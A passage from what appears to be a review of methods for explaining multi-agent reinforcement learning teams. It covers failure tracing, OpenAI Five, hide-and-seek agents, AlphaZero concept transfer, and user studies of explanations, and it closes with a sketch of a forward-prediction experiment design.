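Simulation resolves the common-signal case by showing what agent 2 would do if agent 1 acted differently. More simulation won't resolve the fire or the button game, because the table already contains all the relevant facts. How to divide a joint result between two agents depends on the rule one chooses. Shapley values would give each agent 5 points for the fire, but an observer who saw only those values couldn't tell whether the team would survive the loss of one robot. The table shows this directly, but a larger team has too many combinations to show, so someone has to choose which ones matter.

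The division of an action's effect between agents and state in the 2024 paper has the same problem. Suppose an alternative action would gain 10 points, but only if both the state and the agents' reactions changed. The formula starts with the effect through the agents alone, which is zero here, so it assigns all 10 points to the state. Starting with the state would be just as valid mathematically and would assign all 10 to the agents.

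### Tracing a failure to its source

When a team fails, the first agent to behave strangely may be reacting to a teammate's mistake. In *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) try to find the agent where the failure began, which they call Patient-0.

Their method first looks for agents in a fragile state, where a small change in observation could cause a large change in behavior. It calculates a cost J that rises as the agent becomes less likely to choose its current preferred action. It then changes the observation o by a small amount η and compares the actual cost with a straight-line prediction:

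error = J(o + η) − [ J(o) + slope × η ]

For example, if the predicted cost is 1.1 and the actual cost is 1.6, the error is 0.5. The method flags an agent when its error is well outside the normal range, and the first agent flagged becomes the suspect.

Next, the method checks whether the problem came from a teammate. It uses a critic to estimate how strongly each teammate's action affects the suspect's expected reward, and whether that effect grows faster as the action changes further. It counts only the moments when the effect does grow faster, and weights them by how unusual the teammate's own error was. The teammate with the highest total becomes the new suspect, and the search continues until no teammate has a significant effect or it returns to an earlier suspect.

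In one run with five agents, the researchers disrupted agent 3 from step 5 to step 8. The method flagged agent 1 first, at step 7, then traced the problem back to agent 3. These are the results for two training algorithms, MADDPG and HATRPO:

| Setting | Algorithm | First suspect correct | Correct after tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Navigation, 3 agents** | MADDPG | 95.7% | 98.6% |
| | HATRPO | 99.1% | 99.4% |
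| **Navigation, 5 agents** | MADDPG | 88.1% | 92.8% |
| | HATRPO | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| **StarCraft, 3 agents** | MADDPG | 84.0% | 88.2% |
| | HATRPO | 94.8% | 98.3% |

Most of the accuracy comes from the first step. The evidence for the influence estimates is mixed. Shefin and colleagues disrupted an agent in the same way when its estimated influence on a teammate was high and when it was low. In navigation with three agents, the high-influence disruption made the teammate unstable for longer in 74 to 78 percent of comparisons. In StarCraft, it did so in only 55 to 60 percent, not much above the 50 percent expected by chance.

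The failures were also unusually simple. The researchers caused each one by making a single agent take its worst actions, and the method assumes that every failure has one source. In the button game, if one agent presses and the other waits, the team gets nothing. Either agent could have prevented this by matching the other, so naming one of them Patient-0 would be arbitrary. *DCFA* (2026), which concerns teams of language models, allows for several errors and attributes the failure to the one whose correction would help most. But if two errors are each enough to cause the failure, correcting either one alone doesn't help, so this rule can't choose between them.

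### Whether influence measures help observers

None of these papers shows that an influence measure helps people predict what a team will do. The closest evidence is EMAI's study, in which 36 people watched recordings with the important agents marked by different methods. Seventy-five percent of participants said EMAI's choices fit their intuition better, and 58 percent thought it was useful for finding flaws in the team's strategy. The paper reports no test of whether participants found flaws or could predict the agents' next moves.

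Maliha and Hougen did no human evaluation, and Shefin and colleagues report none. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2023) say researchers should check explanations based on their measure against human intuitions before using them in practice. A forward-prediction test would be more useful, comparing people who had the influence measures with people who had only watched recordings.

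## What people learned by watching OpenAI Five and the hide-and-seek agents

Two of the best-known agent teams, both built by OpenAI, date from 2019. Most of the methods described so far did not exist yet, and people tried to understand the agents mainly by watching them. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, and a second set of agents learned to play hide-and-seek with boxes and ramps. Viewers described both at length and occasionally predicted what the agents would do. Predictions are better evidence of understanding than descriptions because they can fail.

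### What experts saw in OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. In a typical game of about 45 minutes, each OpenAI Five agent made about 20,000 decisions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the agents learned by playing against current and earlier versions of themselves, using 17 of the game's 117 heroes. All five agents ran copies of one network. Each copy had its own memory and an input that identified its hero, but its other inputs were nearly the same as those of the other copies.

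The agents had no channel for sending each other messages. OpenAI (2018) encouraged teamwork through the reward instead, with a setting called team spirit (τ):

reward for hero i = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

τ rose from 0 to 1 during training. If one hero earns 5 and the other four earn nothing, that hero receives all 5 when τ is 0, but each of the five receives 1 when τ is 1.

The professional commentator Blitz, whose team lost to an early version of OpenAI Five, said it felt like "five selfless players that know a good general strategy." "Selfless" is a fair description of the reward, but nobody could have established that by watching, because a selfish hero might also give up gold for a teammate if it would earn more later with the team ahead. The coordination is also less mysterious than it looked because, as Irpan (2018) points out, each agent could see its teammates' positions,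 health and recently used skills, and so could work out what they had just done.

Viewers could also mistake scripted behavior for learned behavior. For example, they might explain a purchase as part of the team's learned plan, when OpenAI had written fixed rules for the order in which heroes bought items and abilities.

Descriptions of the team's style could also go out of date. In June 2018, OpenAI noticed that the team gave support heroes a lot of early gold, whereas human teams usually give them gold last. Berner and colleagues report that later agents began to concentrate resources in their strongest heroes, as people do. The final team still moved heroes around the map more than human teams do, attacked more readily with wounded heroes and was quicker to use up its resources. Berner and colleagues describe these differences as broad impressions and say the style is hard to analyze rigorously.

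People who agreed on what the team did could still disagree about why. Against OG, the world champions, OpenAI Five paid early in the game to bring dead heroes back at once, which human teams rarely do. Player.One reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman attributed this to AI's general preference for short-term gains. Yet OpenAI had earlier cited the team's choice of objectives as evidence that it was working toward distant rewards. The training settings support the earlier view. The final discount was 1 − 1/6300 per step of 0.133 seconds, which gives a horizon of 0.133 × 6300 seconds, or about 14 minutes. But a long horizon doesn't explain this choice, since buying a hero back early could help the team either at once or much later.

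OpenAI's evidence that professionals copied its agents is about an earlier bot that played one-on-one. Dozens of professionals trained with it, and Blitz said its fast pace had changed how people played one-on-one games. The bot had no teammates, so professionals weren't learning teamwork from it. One of OpenAI Five's team habits was to give up its own safest part of the map to control the enemy's. The agents found this tactic independently, but it was already the prevailing one among professionals.

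People also played alongside the agents. The commentator Sheever said that a bot teammate "gave his life for me" and had believed in her. OpenAI (2019) notes that the agents had trained only with copies of themselves, so the bot may have treated her as another copy. If the bot did believe in her, it should become less willing to make sacrifices after she plays badly several times, whereas an agent that treats everyone as a copy might go on making them.

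### Forecasts and the public games

In August 2018, OpenAI Five played three games against a team of strong players, most of them former professionals. By then, one of the network's outputs estimated its chance of winning. OpenAI (2018) reports that this estimate was 95 percent before the first game, although human observers thought the two teams' heroes were about evenly matched. OpenAI Five won that game in less than 22 minutes.

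This doesn't show that the observers were wrong, because a win is only 1.9 times as likely under a 95 percent forecast as under an even one (0.95 / 0.5). The two forecasts may also have been about different things. The network learned its estimates from games against versions of itself, while the observers knew how people play those heroes. For example, the network gave the hero Earthshaker a low value, which Berner and colleagues attribute to the agents' trouble with the geometry of one of its skills.

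For the third game, the audience deliberately picked a bad combination of heroes for OpenAI Five. The network estimated a 2.9 percent chance of winning, and OpenAI Five lost. The audience had correctly predicted a weakness, but the network's estimate suggests that the combination would have lost even against another copy of OpenAI Five. The choice therefore shows that the audience understood Dota 2, but it is weaker evidence that they understood this team.

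In the first game against OG in April 2019, OpenAI Five's estimate of its chance of winning reached 80 percent within minutes, according to The Register (2019). The score stayed close, and after 18 minutes OG led by 19 kills to 16. At about that time, OpenAI Five killed three heroes in a row and its estimate rose to 95 percent. It won that game and the next. The estimate predicted the winner better than the kill count did, but viewers could not tell from it why OpenAI Five was likely to win.

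OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days in an event called the Arena. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five won 99.4 percent of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. Excluding the 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0 percent. The first human win took 459 games, according to GamesBeat.

Just after the OG match, Irpan (2019) had joked in a heading that a million ordinary teams would "have to win eventually." Ordinary teams did win some games, but predicting this required no knowledge of the agents. One Arena team showed much more understanding of them. It won ten of the 42 human victories, as Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports, and the other 28 winning teams shared the remaining 32. ONE Esports describes the ten wins as a streak and attributes it to split-pushing,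 in which players spread out to attack several parts of the map at once.

Humans won only about 1 percent of their games against OpenAI Five on average, so luck can't explain ten wins in a row. Skill alone probably can't either, since the world champions had lost both their games. Attacking in three places makes sense against a team that relied heavily on large group battles, but the players may have known only that the strategy worked. To find out why, someone would have to vary it, for instance by attacking in two places instead, and predict the result each time.

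### Reading objectives from the agents' memory

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, reasoned that an agent with a plan lasting minutes must store it somewhere, most likely in its network's memory. They trained small additional networks to use the contents of this memory to predict future events, such as the destruction of a tower or a hero's arrival at a location.

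The target for each prediction is 1 when the event happens and shrinks with every step before it:

yₜ = max(γ yₜ₊₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. The target is 0.78 for an event 30 seconds away, 0.61 for one 60 seconds away, and 0.47 for one 90 seconds away. The output therefore depends on both how likely the event is and how soon it would happen. A value of 0.47 could mean that a tower will certainly fall in 90 seconds, or that it has a 60 percent chance of falling in 30 seconds.

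OpenAI trained the agents on 34-second slices of play, too short to show whether an attack took place a minute later. If a predicted event hadn't happened by the end of a slice, the method used the predictor's own output at that point to set the targets for earlier steps. An output of 0.6 at the end would give a target of about 0.45 at the start, 256 steps earlier.

Raiman and colleagues tested the predictors on 1,000 games of self-play. They measured recall (the share of events predicted) and the F1 score, which also penalizes false alarms, and plotted both over training instead of giving final figures. Scores for the team's own objectives peaked after about 10,000 versions of the agent, while scores for the enemy's objectives kept rising until the last version, number 56,000. Predictions came earlier for agents with more training, and the researchers concluded that these agents planned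 30 to 90 seconds ahead, although they wrote "minutes" in the abstract. The timing analysis counts only correct predictions, so it doesn't show how often a prediction made 90 seconds ahead was a false alarm.

In the first game against OG, the predictors indicated an attack on the middle towers, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. In the second game, they indicated an attack on a tower in the enemy base. An enemy hero came to defend it, and the prediction disappeared. The agents may have changed their plan. But if every failed prediction counts as a change of plan, no result could show that the agents had no plan, so researchers should score predictions against what happened.

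The predictors show that the memory contains information about the future, but that doesn't mean the agents had a plan. They could also predict when the *enemy* would destroy a building, which can't have been the agents' own plan. If five heroes are walking toward a damaged tower, their positions alone make an attack likely. A useful control would be to train the same predictors on the visible game state. Any advantage from using the memory would then come from information a viewer can't see. Activation patching, described earlier, would be a more direct test of planning.

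The predictions could still help an observer who doesn't care where they come from. Raiman and colleagues drew them on the map as lines from each hero to its expected target, which makes an attack visible before it begins. They didn't measure whether people predicted the game better with the lines than without them.

### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move objects or lock them in place. The hiders received 1 point per step if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker saw any of them, while the seekers received the opposite. The seekers couldn't move for the first 96 of the 240 steps. Nothing in the reward mentioned boxes or ramps, yet the agents went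 through six strategies:

| Strategy | Games played before it appeared | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| **Running and chasing** | – | Hiders fled and seekers followed |
| **Fort building** | 25 million | Hiders locked boxes together or against walls and hid inside |
| **Ramp use** | 100 million | Seekers climbed ramps to get into the forts |
| **Ramp defense** | 110 million | Hiders moved the ramps far away and locked them |
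| **Box surfing** | 380 million | Seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then rode it to the fort |
| **Surf defense** | Later | Hiders locked every box before building |

Baker and colleagues identified the strategies by watching games and tracking how far objects moved and how many the agents locked. When hiders learned to build forts, they moved and locked many more boxes before the seekers could move. But box surfing caused only a slight rise in box movement, and nobody could have recognized it from that number alone. The researchers could see what the agents were doing by watching games, and they used the statistics to tell when a strategy became common. The hiders' reward was less useful. It kept falling even after they learned to defend against surfing, probably because small teams didn't have time to lock every box.

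The researchers had expected ramp defense to be the last strategy and were surprised when two more emerged. Box surfing worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along while holding the box it stood on. A person who thought of the seekers as children playing hide-and-seek would not have predicted box surfing.

A similar surprise came in a variant where the hiders had to protect food. Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. Instead, the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner and boxed them in. In another variant, where the hiders could earn extra reward by eating food out of sight, they learned to build their forts around it, which was closer to what the researchers expected. The researchers knew these agents better than anyone, and their record shows that understanding past strategies can be a poor guide to what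 further training will produce.

Baker and colleagues also say that the hiders divided their work efficiently. Teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. But two hiders that ignored each other could also lock more boxes than one. On average, each member of a pair locked only about 63 percent as many boxes as a lone hider, and each member of a trio only about 45 percent. This could be because they got in each other's way or ran out of boxes. Counting how often two hiders went for the same box would better test whether they divided the work.

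### Can fort builders build a shelter?

"Fort building" describes what the hiders' boxes look like to a person. In ordinary games, the boxes would look like a fort whether the hiders were responding to gaps through which a seeker could see them or had learned which arrangements of boxes and walls usually work.

Baker and colleagues tested the agents on five new tasks outside the game. They trained the agents further on each task, then compared them with agents trained from scratch and agents previously trained to seek out unfamiliar situations. In the counting task, they trained only a new output based on the agent's memory.

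| Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| **Count boxes that have moved out of sight** | Slightly worse than agents trained to explore |
| **Lock a box and return to the start** | Slightly better than both |
| **Lock four boxes in an unknown order** | Slightly better than both |
| **Put boxes on marked sites** | Slightly better than both |
| **Build a shelter around a cylinder** | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slower to learn |

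Experience of hide-and-seek gave the agents no advantage in the last task, which is the closest to fort building. Baker and colleagues also tested agents from each stage of training. On the building tasks, agents that had only learned to run and chase did about as well as those that had learned to build forts. But in the task of returning to the start, which tests memory, agents from the final stage did 20 percent better than those from the first.

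These results count against the idea that the hiders had a general shelter-building skill, but they don't show that the hiders merely repeated fixed arrangements. The new tasks had no seekers, and the researchers reset the network's final layer, so a skill tied to being chased might not have transferred. Other tests changed the original game without retraining the agents. The hiders' reward fell only gradually with up to six hiders or four ramps, so they could cope with numbers they had never encountered.

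A more direct test would change one thing, such as making the boxes transparent, without retraining the hiders. If the hiders still shut themselves in, they are not responding to whether the seekers can see them.

### Measuring what grandmasters learned

A study of AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing itself, tested whether people could learn from a trained network. AlphaZero is a single agent, so the study says nothing about teamwork, but it measured learning instead of relying on commentary. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, first looked for concepts in the network's internal signals. They represented each concept as a list of numbers, v, found by solving

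minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ is the network's internal state along the line of play it selects, and z⁻ is its state along a worse one. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps most of them at zero. The inequality can be reversed for plans that avoid something. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that helped an earlier version of AlphaZero improve and that fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

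Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved chess puzzles based on these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and went on to new puzzles based on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| **2** | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| **3** | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| **4** | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **All** | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

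Their scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because whole-puzzle changes that fit this pattern give at least 0.3 by the usual formula. The gain is therefore less than three standard errors above zero instead of seven, though still unlikely to be chance. But no comparison group practiced on other puzzles, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general.

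The puzzles come close to forward prediction, because the correct answer is the move AlphaZero chose in a position the player hadn't seen. However, the grandmasters were looking for the best move, not AlphaZero's. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final round but chose another, which counted as wrong. A player may therefore have understood AlphaZero better than the score suggests. Conversely, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before any teaching but missed some of the ideas behind it. Asking separately for the best move, AlphaZero's likely move and the reason for it would distinguish these cases.

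## User studies of explanations of agent teams

Most of the evidence on whether explanations of agent teams help people comes from Boggess and colleagues, who ran experiments in 2022, 2023 and 2025 and scored people's answers as right or wrong. Two other groups asked people to predict behavior. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) used a rescue team of two agents. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, used a strategy game in which one learned player commands all the units on its side. The remaining studies collected only opinions. Where a result in the table has two numbers, the first is for the researchers' own method.

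| Study | People | Comparison | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Boggess and colleagues, 2022, summaries** | 116 | Chart or animation | Say which robots did what | 1.8 or 0.9 of 2 |
| **The same, answers to questions** | 116 | Filtered or unfiltered text | Apply the text to a map | 5.2 or 2.3 of 6 |
| **Boggess and colleagues, 2023** | 88 | All failures or only the first | Judge a new plan | 3.1 or 0.6 of 4 |
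| **Boggess and colleagues, 2025, summaries** | 20 | Joint plans or separate graphs | Say who does what, and in what order | 4.25 or 3.1 of 6 |
| **The same, answers to questions** | 21 | Text with or without "may" | Say what can happen | Effect sizes of 2.16 to 2.96 |
| ***Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*** | 29 | Four kinds of text, or none | Predict one agent's next action | Odds of success 4 times those with no text |
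| **Zhang and colleagues, *CausalXRL*** | 8 | Causal graph or feature scores | Predict the next few steps | 8 of 8 or 4 of 8 |
| **Wai and colleagues, 2026** | 31 | Clips without, then with, text | Rate the text | Medians of 3.8 to 4.0 of 5 |
| ***Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System*** | 36 | Agents marked by different methods | Give opinions | 75% found its choices more intuitive |

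### Charts, animations and filtered answers

Boggess and colleagues recruited 116 people for their 2022 study through university mailing lists, and 76 were between 18 and 24. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about search-and-rescue robots and earned a bonus for correct answers. Everyone used both kinds of explanation. For the summaries, half answered the first two questions with a chart and the other two with an animation, and the other half did the reverse.

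The spread of the scores suggests that the result depended heavily on which questions the researchers asked. With the animation, people averaged 0.9 out of 2, and the standard deviation was 0.4. If the two questions had been equally hard, it would have been about 0.7. A standard deviation of 0.4 means roughly five in six people got exactly one question right, which would happen if one question in each pair was easy to answer from the animation and the other was nearly impossible.

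The questions about filtered and unfiltered text required a little more than reading, because people had to apply a rule from the text to a map. In one sample text, robot III rescues the victim when it and robot I both detect the victim, or when it and robot II both do. People then had to find the robots on a map and use this rule to decide whether robot III rescues the victim there.

With the unfiltered text, people did about as well as they would have by guessing. Each person answered six questions with each kind of text. In the published samples, the "when" and "why not" questions have two possible answers, and the "what" question has six. If the other questions had the same form, choosing at random would give an average of

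4 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/6 ≈ 2.3

This is exactly the score for the unfiltered text. The filtered text scored 5.2, which shows that most people could use it, but not how much it added to what they could have worked out from the map alone. A person with a map and some common sense may do better than chance.

Boggess and colleagues seem to have treated each answer as if it came from a different person, which exaggerates the precision of their results. They name a paired t-test, which compares each person's two scores and has 115 degrees of freedom for 116 people. But they report 462 and 1,390 degrees of freedom. These are the numbers of answers minus two (116 × 4 = 464 and 116 × 12 = 1,392), as in a test of two unrelated groups of answers. For the filtered and unfiltered texts, such a test would give a t of about 21.5, close to the reported 21.1.

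This does not change the conclusions. Even in the worst case, where the people who did best with one explanation did worst with the other, the reported averages and standard deviations give a t above 9 for both comparisons. The small number of questions is a more serious limit. Only four were about the summaries, and recruiting more people would not show whether charts also help with other questions.

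Participants rated the filtered text significantly higher on all seven measures, including understanding and trust. They rated the chart above the animation only on completeness, and Boggess and colleagues suggest that people liked watching the robots move.

### When the rival text lacks the answer

In the 2023 study, 88 people saw the team's own plan (A), a different plan (B) and an explanation of why the team couldn't carry out B. They then judged whether a third plan (C) was possible, choosing "yes", "no" or "not sure".

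In the published example, plan B is the faulty rescue plan discussed earlier, which puts the obstacle before the fire and has robot I rescue the victim alone. The new method's text gives both reasons plan B fails, while the rival text, from a method adapted from work on single agents, gives only the first, the order of the tasks. Plan C puts the fire first but still has robot I rescue the victim alone, so the correct answer is "no". Boggess and colleagues acknowledge that people couldn't answer this correctly without the second reason.

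People averaged 3.1 out of 4 with the full text and 0.6 with the rival. Guessing between "yes" and "no" would give 2, and choosing at random among all three answers would give 1.3. There are two ways to score below both:

- **The text misled people.** Plan C fixes the only problem that the rival text mentions, so a trusting reader would answer "yes".
- **People knew that they didn't know.** A careful reader would answer "not sure". This is the most the rival text justifies, but the study counts it as wrong.

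The paper doesn't report how often people chose each answer. Whether people are unsure or misled matters in practice, because an unsure operator can check, while a misled one may send a robot to do a job it can't do alone.

The rival text seems to have misled participants. They rated whether the explanations gave them all the information they needed to answer the questions. Those who kept choosing "not sure" should have rated the rival text low, but its ratings were not significantly lower than the full text's. Boggess and colleagues suggest that participants misjudged the rival text's completeness because they didn't know how many failures each plan contained.

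The rival method must have another flaw besides stopping at the first failure. In two of the four questions in each round, the rejected plan had only one failure. Even if all the correct answers given with the rival method's explanations came from those two questions, people got only 30 percent of those questions right. The researchers report that the rival method could also miss the need for cooperation, which would explain the low scores on these questions too.

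The 2025 study of 21 people has a similar problem. Its new method separates conditions that must hold from those that may, while the rival lists only definite ones. Here is a sample "what" question, slightly shortened:

| | Content |
|---|---|
| **Text, definite** | After robot 2 checks the stairs, the team rescues the victim and removes the obstacle |
| **Text, possible** | The team may fight the fire |
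| **Question** | Which tasks could occur after robot 2 checks the stairs? |

The correct answer is everything in the text. If the rival text leaves out the fire because it is only possible, a person who copies its list will get the question wrong. The sample "why not" question also offers "maybe" as an answer, but nothing in the rival text gives a reader a reason to choose it.

This helps explain the huge effect sizes of 2.16 for "when", 2.96 for "why not" and 2.69 for "what". An effect size here is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of people's improvements, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Each person answered only two questions of each type with each text, so nobody could improve by more than two. If each answer counts as simply right or wrong, only one pattern of improvements fits the printed t of 13.23 for "why not" and only one fits the 12.05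 for "what":

| Improvement with the new text | "Why not" | "What" |
|---|---|---|
| **Two more correct** | 15 people | 13 people |
| **One more correct** | 5 people | 7 people |
| **No change** | 1 person | 1 person |

Of the 21 people, 15 got both "why not" questions wrong with the rival text and both right with the new text. If people had chosen at random among the three answers, only about nine would have got both wrong. The rival text seems to have led many of them to the wrong answer, as in 2023.

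### A closer contest between summaries

The 2025 comparison of summaries was fairer because both kinds contained much of the relevant information. Twenty people answered questions about which robots can do a task, which are most likely to do it, and whether one task must always come before another. The baseline summary showed a separate graph for each robot, highlighting the robot's most likely sequence of tasks. People averaged 3.1 out of 6 with these graphs and 4.25 with the new summaries, an effect size of 0.96.

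Boggess and colleagues made the new summaries by converting each Hasse diagram from the paper's theory into a table of robots and tasks, with a list of rules about their order. The study therefore supports the tables and rules, but it doesn't show whether people can read the diagrams.

The summaries also lacked the information needed to answer some of the questions. Each summary showed the three most common plans from 100 runs. A task that comes first in all three may come second in a rarer plan, so a person who says that it "must always" come first is guessing about the other runs. Like other side-by-side summaries, the graphs could suggest a combination that never occurs.

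Boggess and colleagues told participants their scores, which were better with the new summaries, before asking for ratings. Even so, participants rated the new summaries significantly higher only for completeness. The researchers suggest this may be because the flowchart style of the graphs was more familiar.

### Predicting the next move

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* tested explanations on 29 university students. They watched part of a rescue by a medic and an engineer, predicted what one of them would do next, read an explanation and predicted again. The correct answer was the agent's actual next action, so a false explanation could lower a student's score. A language model wrote some of the explanations from a path through a decision tree and others from recorded examples of behavior. The rest either gave the tree path in stock phrases or were written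 by a human expert.

The text based on the tree path multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by 4.0 compared with no explanation. For example, people who were right half the time without it would be right 80 percent of the time with it. The researchers found no significant difference between this text and the expert's, but with 29 participants they could have missed a real one.

The odds with the tree-path text were 14.2 times those with the text based on recorded examples and 18.1 times those with the stock phrases. Both ratios are much larger than 4.0, so the latter two texts seem to have made people's predictions worse than no explanation at all. If people started at 50 percent, the ratios would put them at about 22 percent with recorded examples and 18 percent with stock phrases. The paper doesn't discuss these drops or test whether they are significant. They are surprising because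 people had more time to think before their second prediction, which should have helped.

When a study compares only two explanations, one can beat the other by a wide margin without helping participants, because the other may leave them worse off than no explanation would.

The harm did not show in participants' preferences. In 81 direct comparisons, they found the text based on recorded examples about as helpful as the one based on the tree path. Some later said they had noticed that the example-based text didn't fit the agent's strategy but accepted it because it could have been true of another agent. Participants also preferred the expert's text to the tree-path text, although the two led to similar predictions.

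This experiment comes closest to a test of forward prediction, but it barely tests whether participants understood the teamwork. The researchers wrote the agents' strategies by hand, and each question asked only about one agent's next action. A participant could predict the engineer's moves without understanding how those moves helped the medic.

The *CausalXRL* experiment involved more units but far fewer participants. All eight had played strategy games for over seven years. They saw a moment in a game and chose what they thought would happen a few steps later. In one condition, they had a graph of how the numbers of different units affect one another, which could show, for example, that more ranged units on one side lead to fewer heavy units on the other. In the other condition, they had scores for how much each feature of the game mattered, and could look back at earlier moments.

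All eight answers were correct with the graph and four of eight without it. Everyone took part in both conditions, so this appears to be one question per person in each. Four people then did better with the graph and nobody did worse. If the graph made no difference, all four differences would favor the same condition one time in eight:

2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

Zhang and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and not designed for such comparisons. Participants given the graph also couldn't look back, so the two conditions differed in more than the explanation. Because a single learned player controls every unit, the experiment provides little evidence about agents that must coordinate using their own observations.

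### Ratings without a test

Wai and colleagues asked 31 people to watch ten StarCraft episodes, first without an explanation and then with the strategy that MEASE had extracted. The session took about 30 minutes. Participants rated six statements from 1 to 5, and these are the medians:

| | One target | Eight targets |
|---|---|---|
| **Clarity** | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| **Usefulness** | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| **Satisfaction** | 3.8 | 3.8 |

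These ratings are favorable, close to "agree". But one of the usefulness statements was that the explanation contained accurate information, which viewers could not judge well. They could check whether the tanks moved west as described, but not whether the spreading moves were essential.

Wai and colleagues could have used the altered strategies they ran as scripts to test the ratings, by showing some participants the correct text and others a version that won far fewer battles. If both groups gave a median rating of 3.8, the ratings would measure how reasonable a text sounds instead of how accurate it is. *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2024) briefly describes an earlier StarCraft study that also measured perceived explainability.

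The opinions about EMAI's important agents and the ratings of MIXRTs, described earlier, have the same limit. They can show whether people will tolerate an explanation, which matters because people don't benefit from explanations they won't read. But they can't show whether the explanation helps them, because people in the rescue experiment were equally happy with an explanation that helped them and one that seemed to mislead them.

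### The case for these tests, and their limits

Boggess and colleagues had good reasons for their designs. Few researchers in the field test explanations on people, and questions with right or wrong answers are a clear improvement on ratings. Having each person use both methods removes differences in ability between groups. The alternative text also takes time and attention to read, so the new method can't do better just because people spent longer on the problem. In 2023 the researchers used the same page layout for both texts and prepared all the explanations in advance, so that everyone answered the same questions.

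Explanation methods designed for single agents leave out cooperation, and the low scores show that readers don't infer it themselves. Developers who plan to reuse such a method for a team should account for this.

These experiments mostly test whether people can use an explanation, not whether it is true. In all three papers, the sample questions that ask people to read or apply an explanation begin with some form of "based on the explanation". In the 2022 example, a participant who answered "yes, robot III rescues the victim" would earn the bonus even if the real robot did not.

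Three more limits affect how widely the results apply. Most participants in the scored experiments were students or other young adults from university mailing lists, and the only experienced players were the eight in the *CausalXRL* study. The teams shown to participants were also small. Boggess and colleagues generated explanations for up to 19 agents in 2022, but the published sample questions for participants involve three robots, and the 2025 question study used four. Finally, no participants returned after a day or a week, so the studies did not test whether people remember what they learned.

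Boggess and colleagues also chose all the questions in their tests. Someone in charge of real robots would first have to notice that something is odd and think of the right question, such as why robot I is waiting. An explanation system could score well in these experiments and still be of little use to a person who doesn't know what to ask.

### A forward-prediction test for a team

A better experiment could start with two rescue teams that perform equally well but coordinate differently. Suppose that when robot III is late, robot I waits beside the victim in the first team and goes to look for robot III in the second. The researchers would write explanations of both teams with the same method and then divide participants into three groups:

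| Group | What people see |
|---|---|
| **Recordings** | Runs of the first team |
| **Correct explanation** | The same runs and an explanation of the first team |
| **Swapped explanation** | The same runs and an explanation of the second team |

All three groups would have the same amount of time. The two explanations would be equally clear and detailed, so if people predict better with the correct one, the reason must be its information about the team. Comparing the correct explanation with recordings alone would show whether it is worth having. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) included a similar condition without explanations for a single StarCraft agent.

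The test situations should not appear in the recordings or the text. Two studies of single agents offer models for this. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) tested people on situations left out of a summary, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) moved the agent to a different starting place. For a team, some situations should also break the usual coordination, such as by disabling robot III just after the fire is out. The researchers would run the team many times from each situation and take the correct answers from those runs.

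People should predict what the robots do together, and give probabilities instead of a single answer. The button game shows why, in the version where both agents follow the same coin. One observer knows only that each agent presses half the time, and another also knows that they always match. A standard way to score their forecasts is the Brier score, where lower is better:

score = Σ (forecast − outcome)²

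The sum runs over the possible outcomes, and the outcome is 1 for what happened and 0 for everything else.

| | Both press | Only agent 1 presses | Only agent 2 presses | Both wait | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Knows each agent's habits** | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.75 |
| **Knows that they match** | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.50 |

If the researchers asked about each agent separately, both observers would answer "50 percent" every time and get the same score. The researchers have to ask about the pair to find out that one observer understands the teamwork. Asking for probabilities also solves the problem with "not sure" in the 2023 study, because an uncertain person can spread the forecast over several outcomes and be penalized less than someone who is confidently wrong.

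Such a study need not be larger than the existing ones. Suppose, for a simple estimate, that people's accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and that the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 10 points at the usual 5 percent significance level. The number of people needed in each group is

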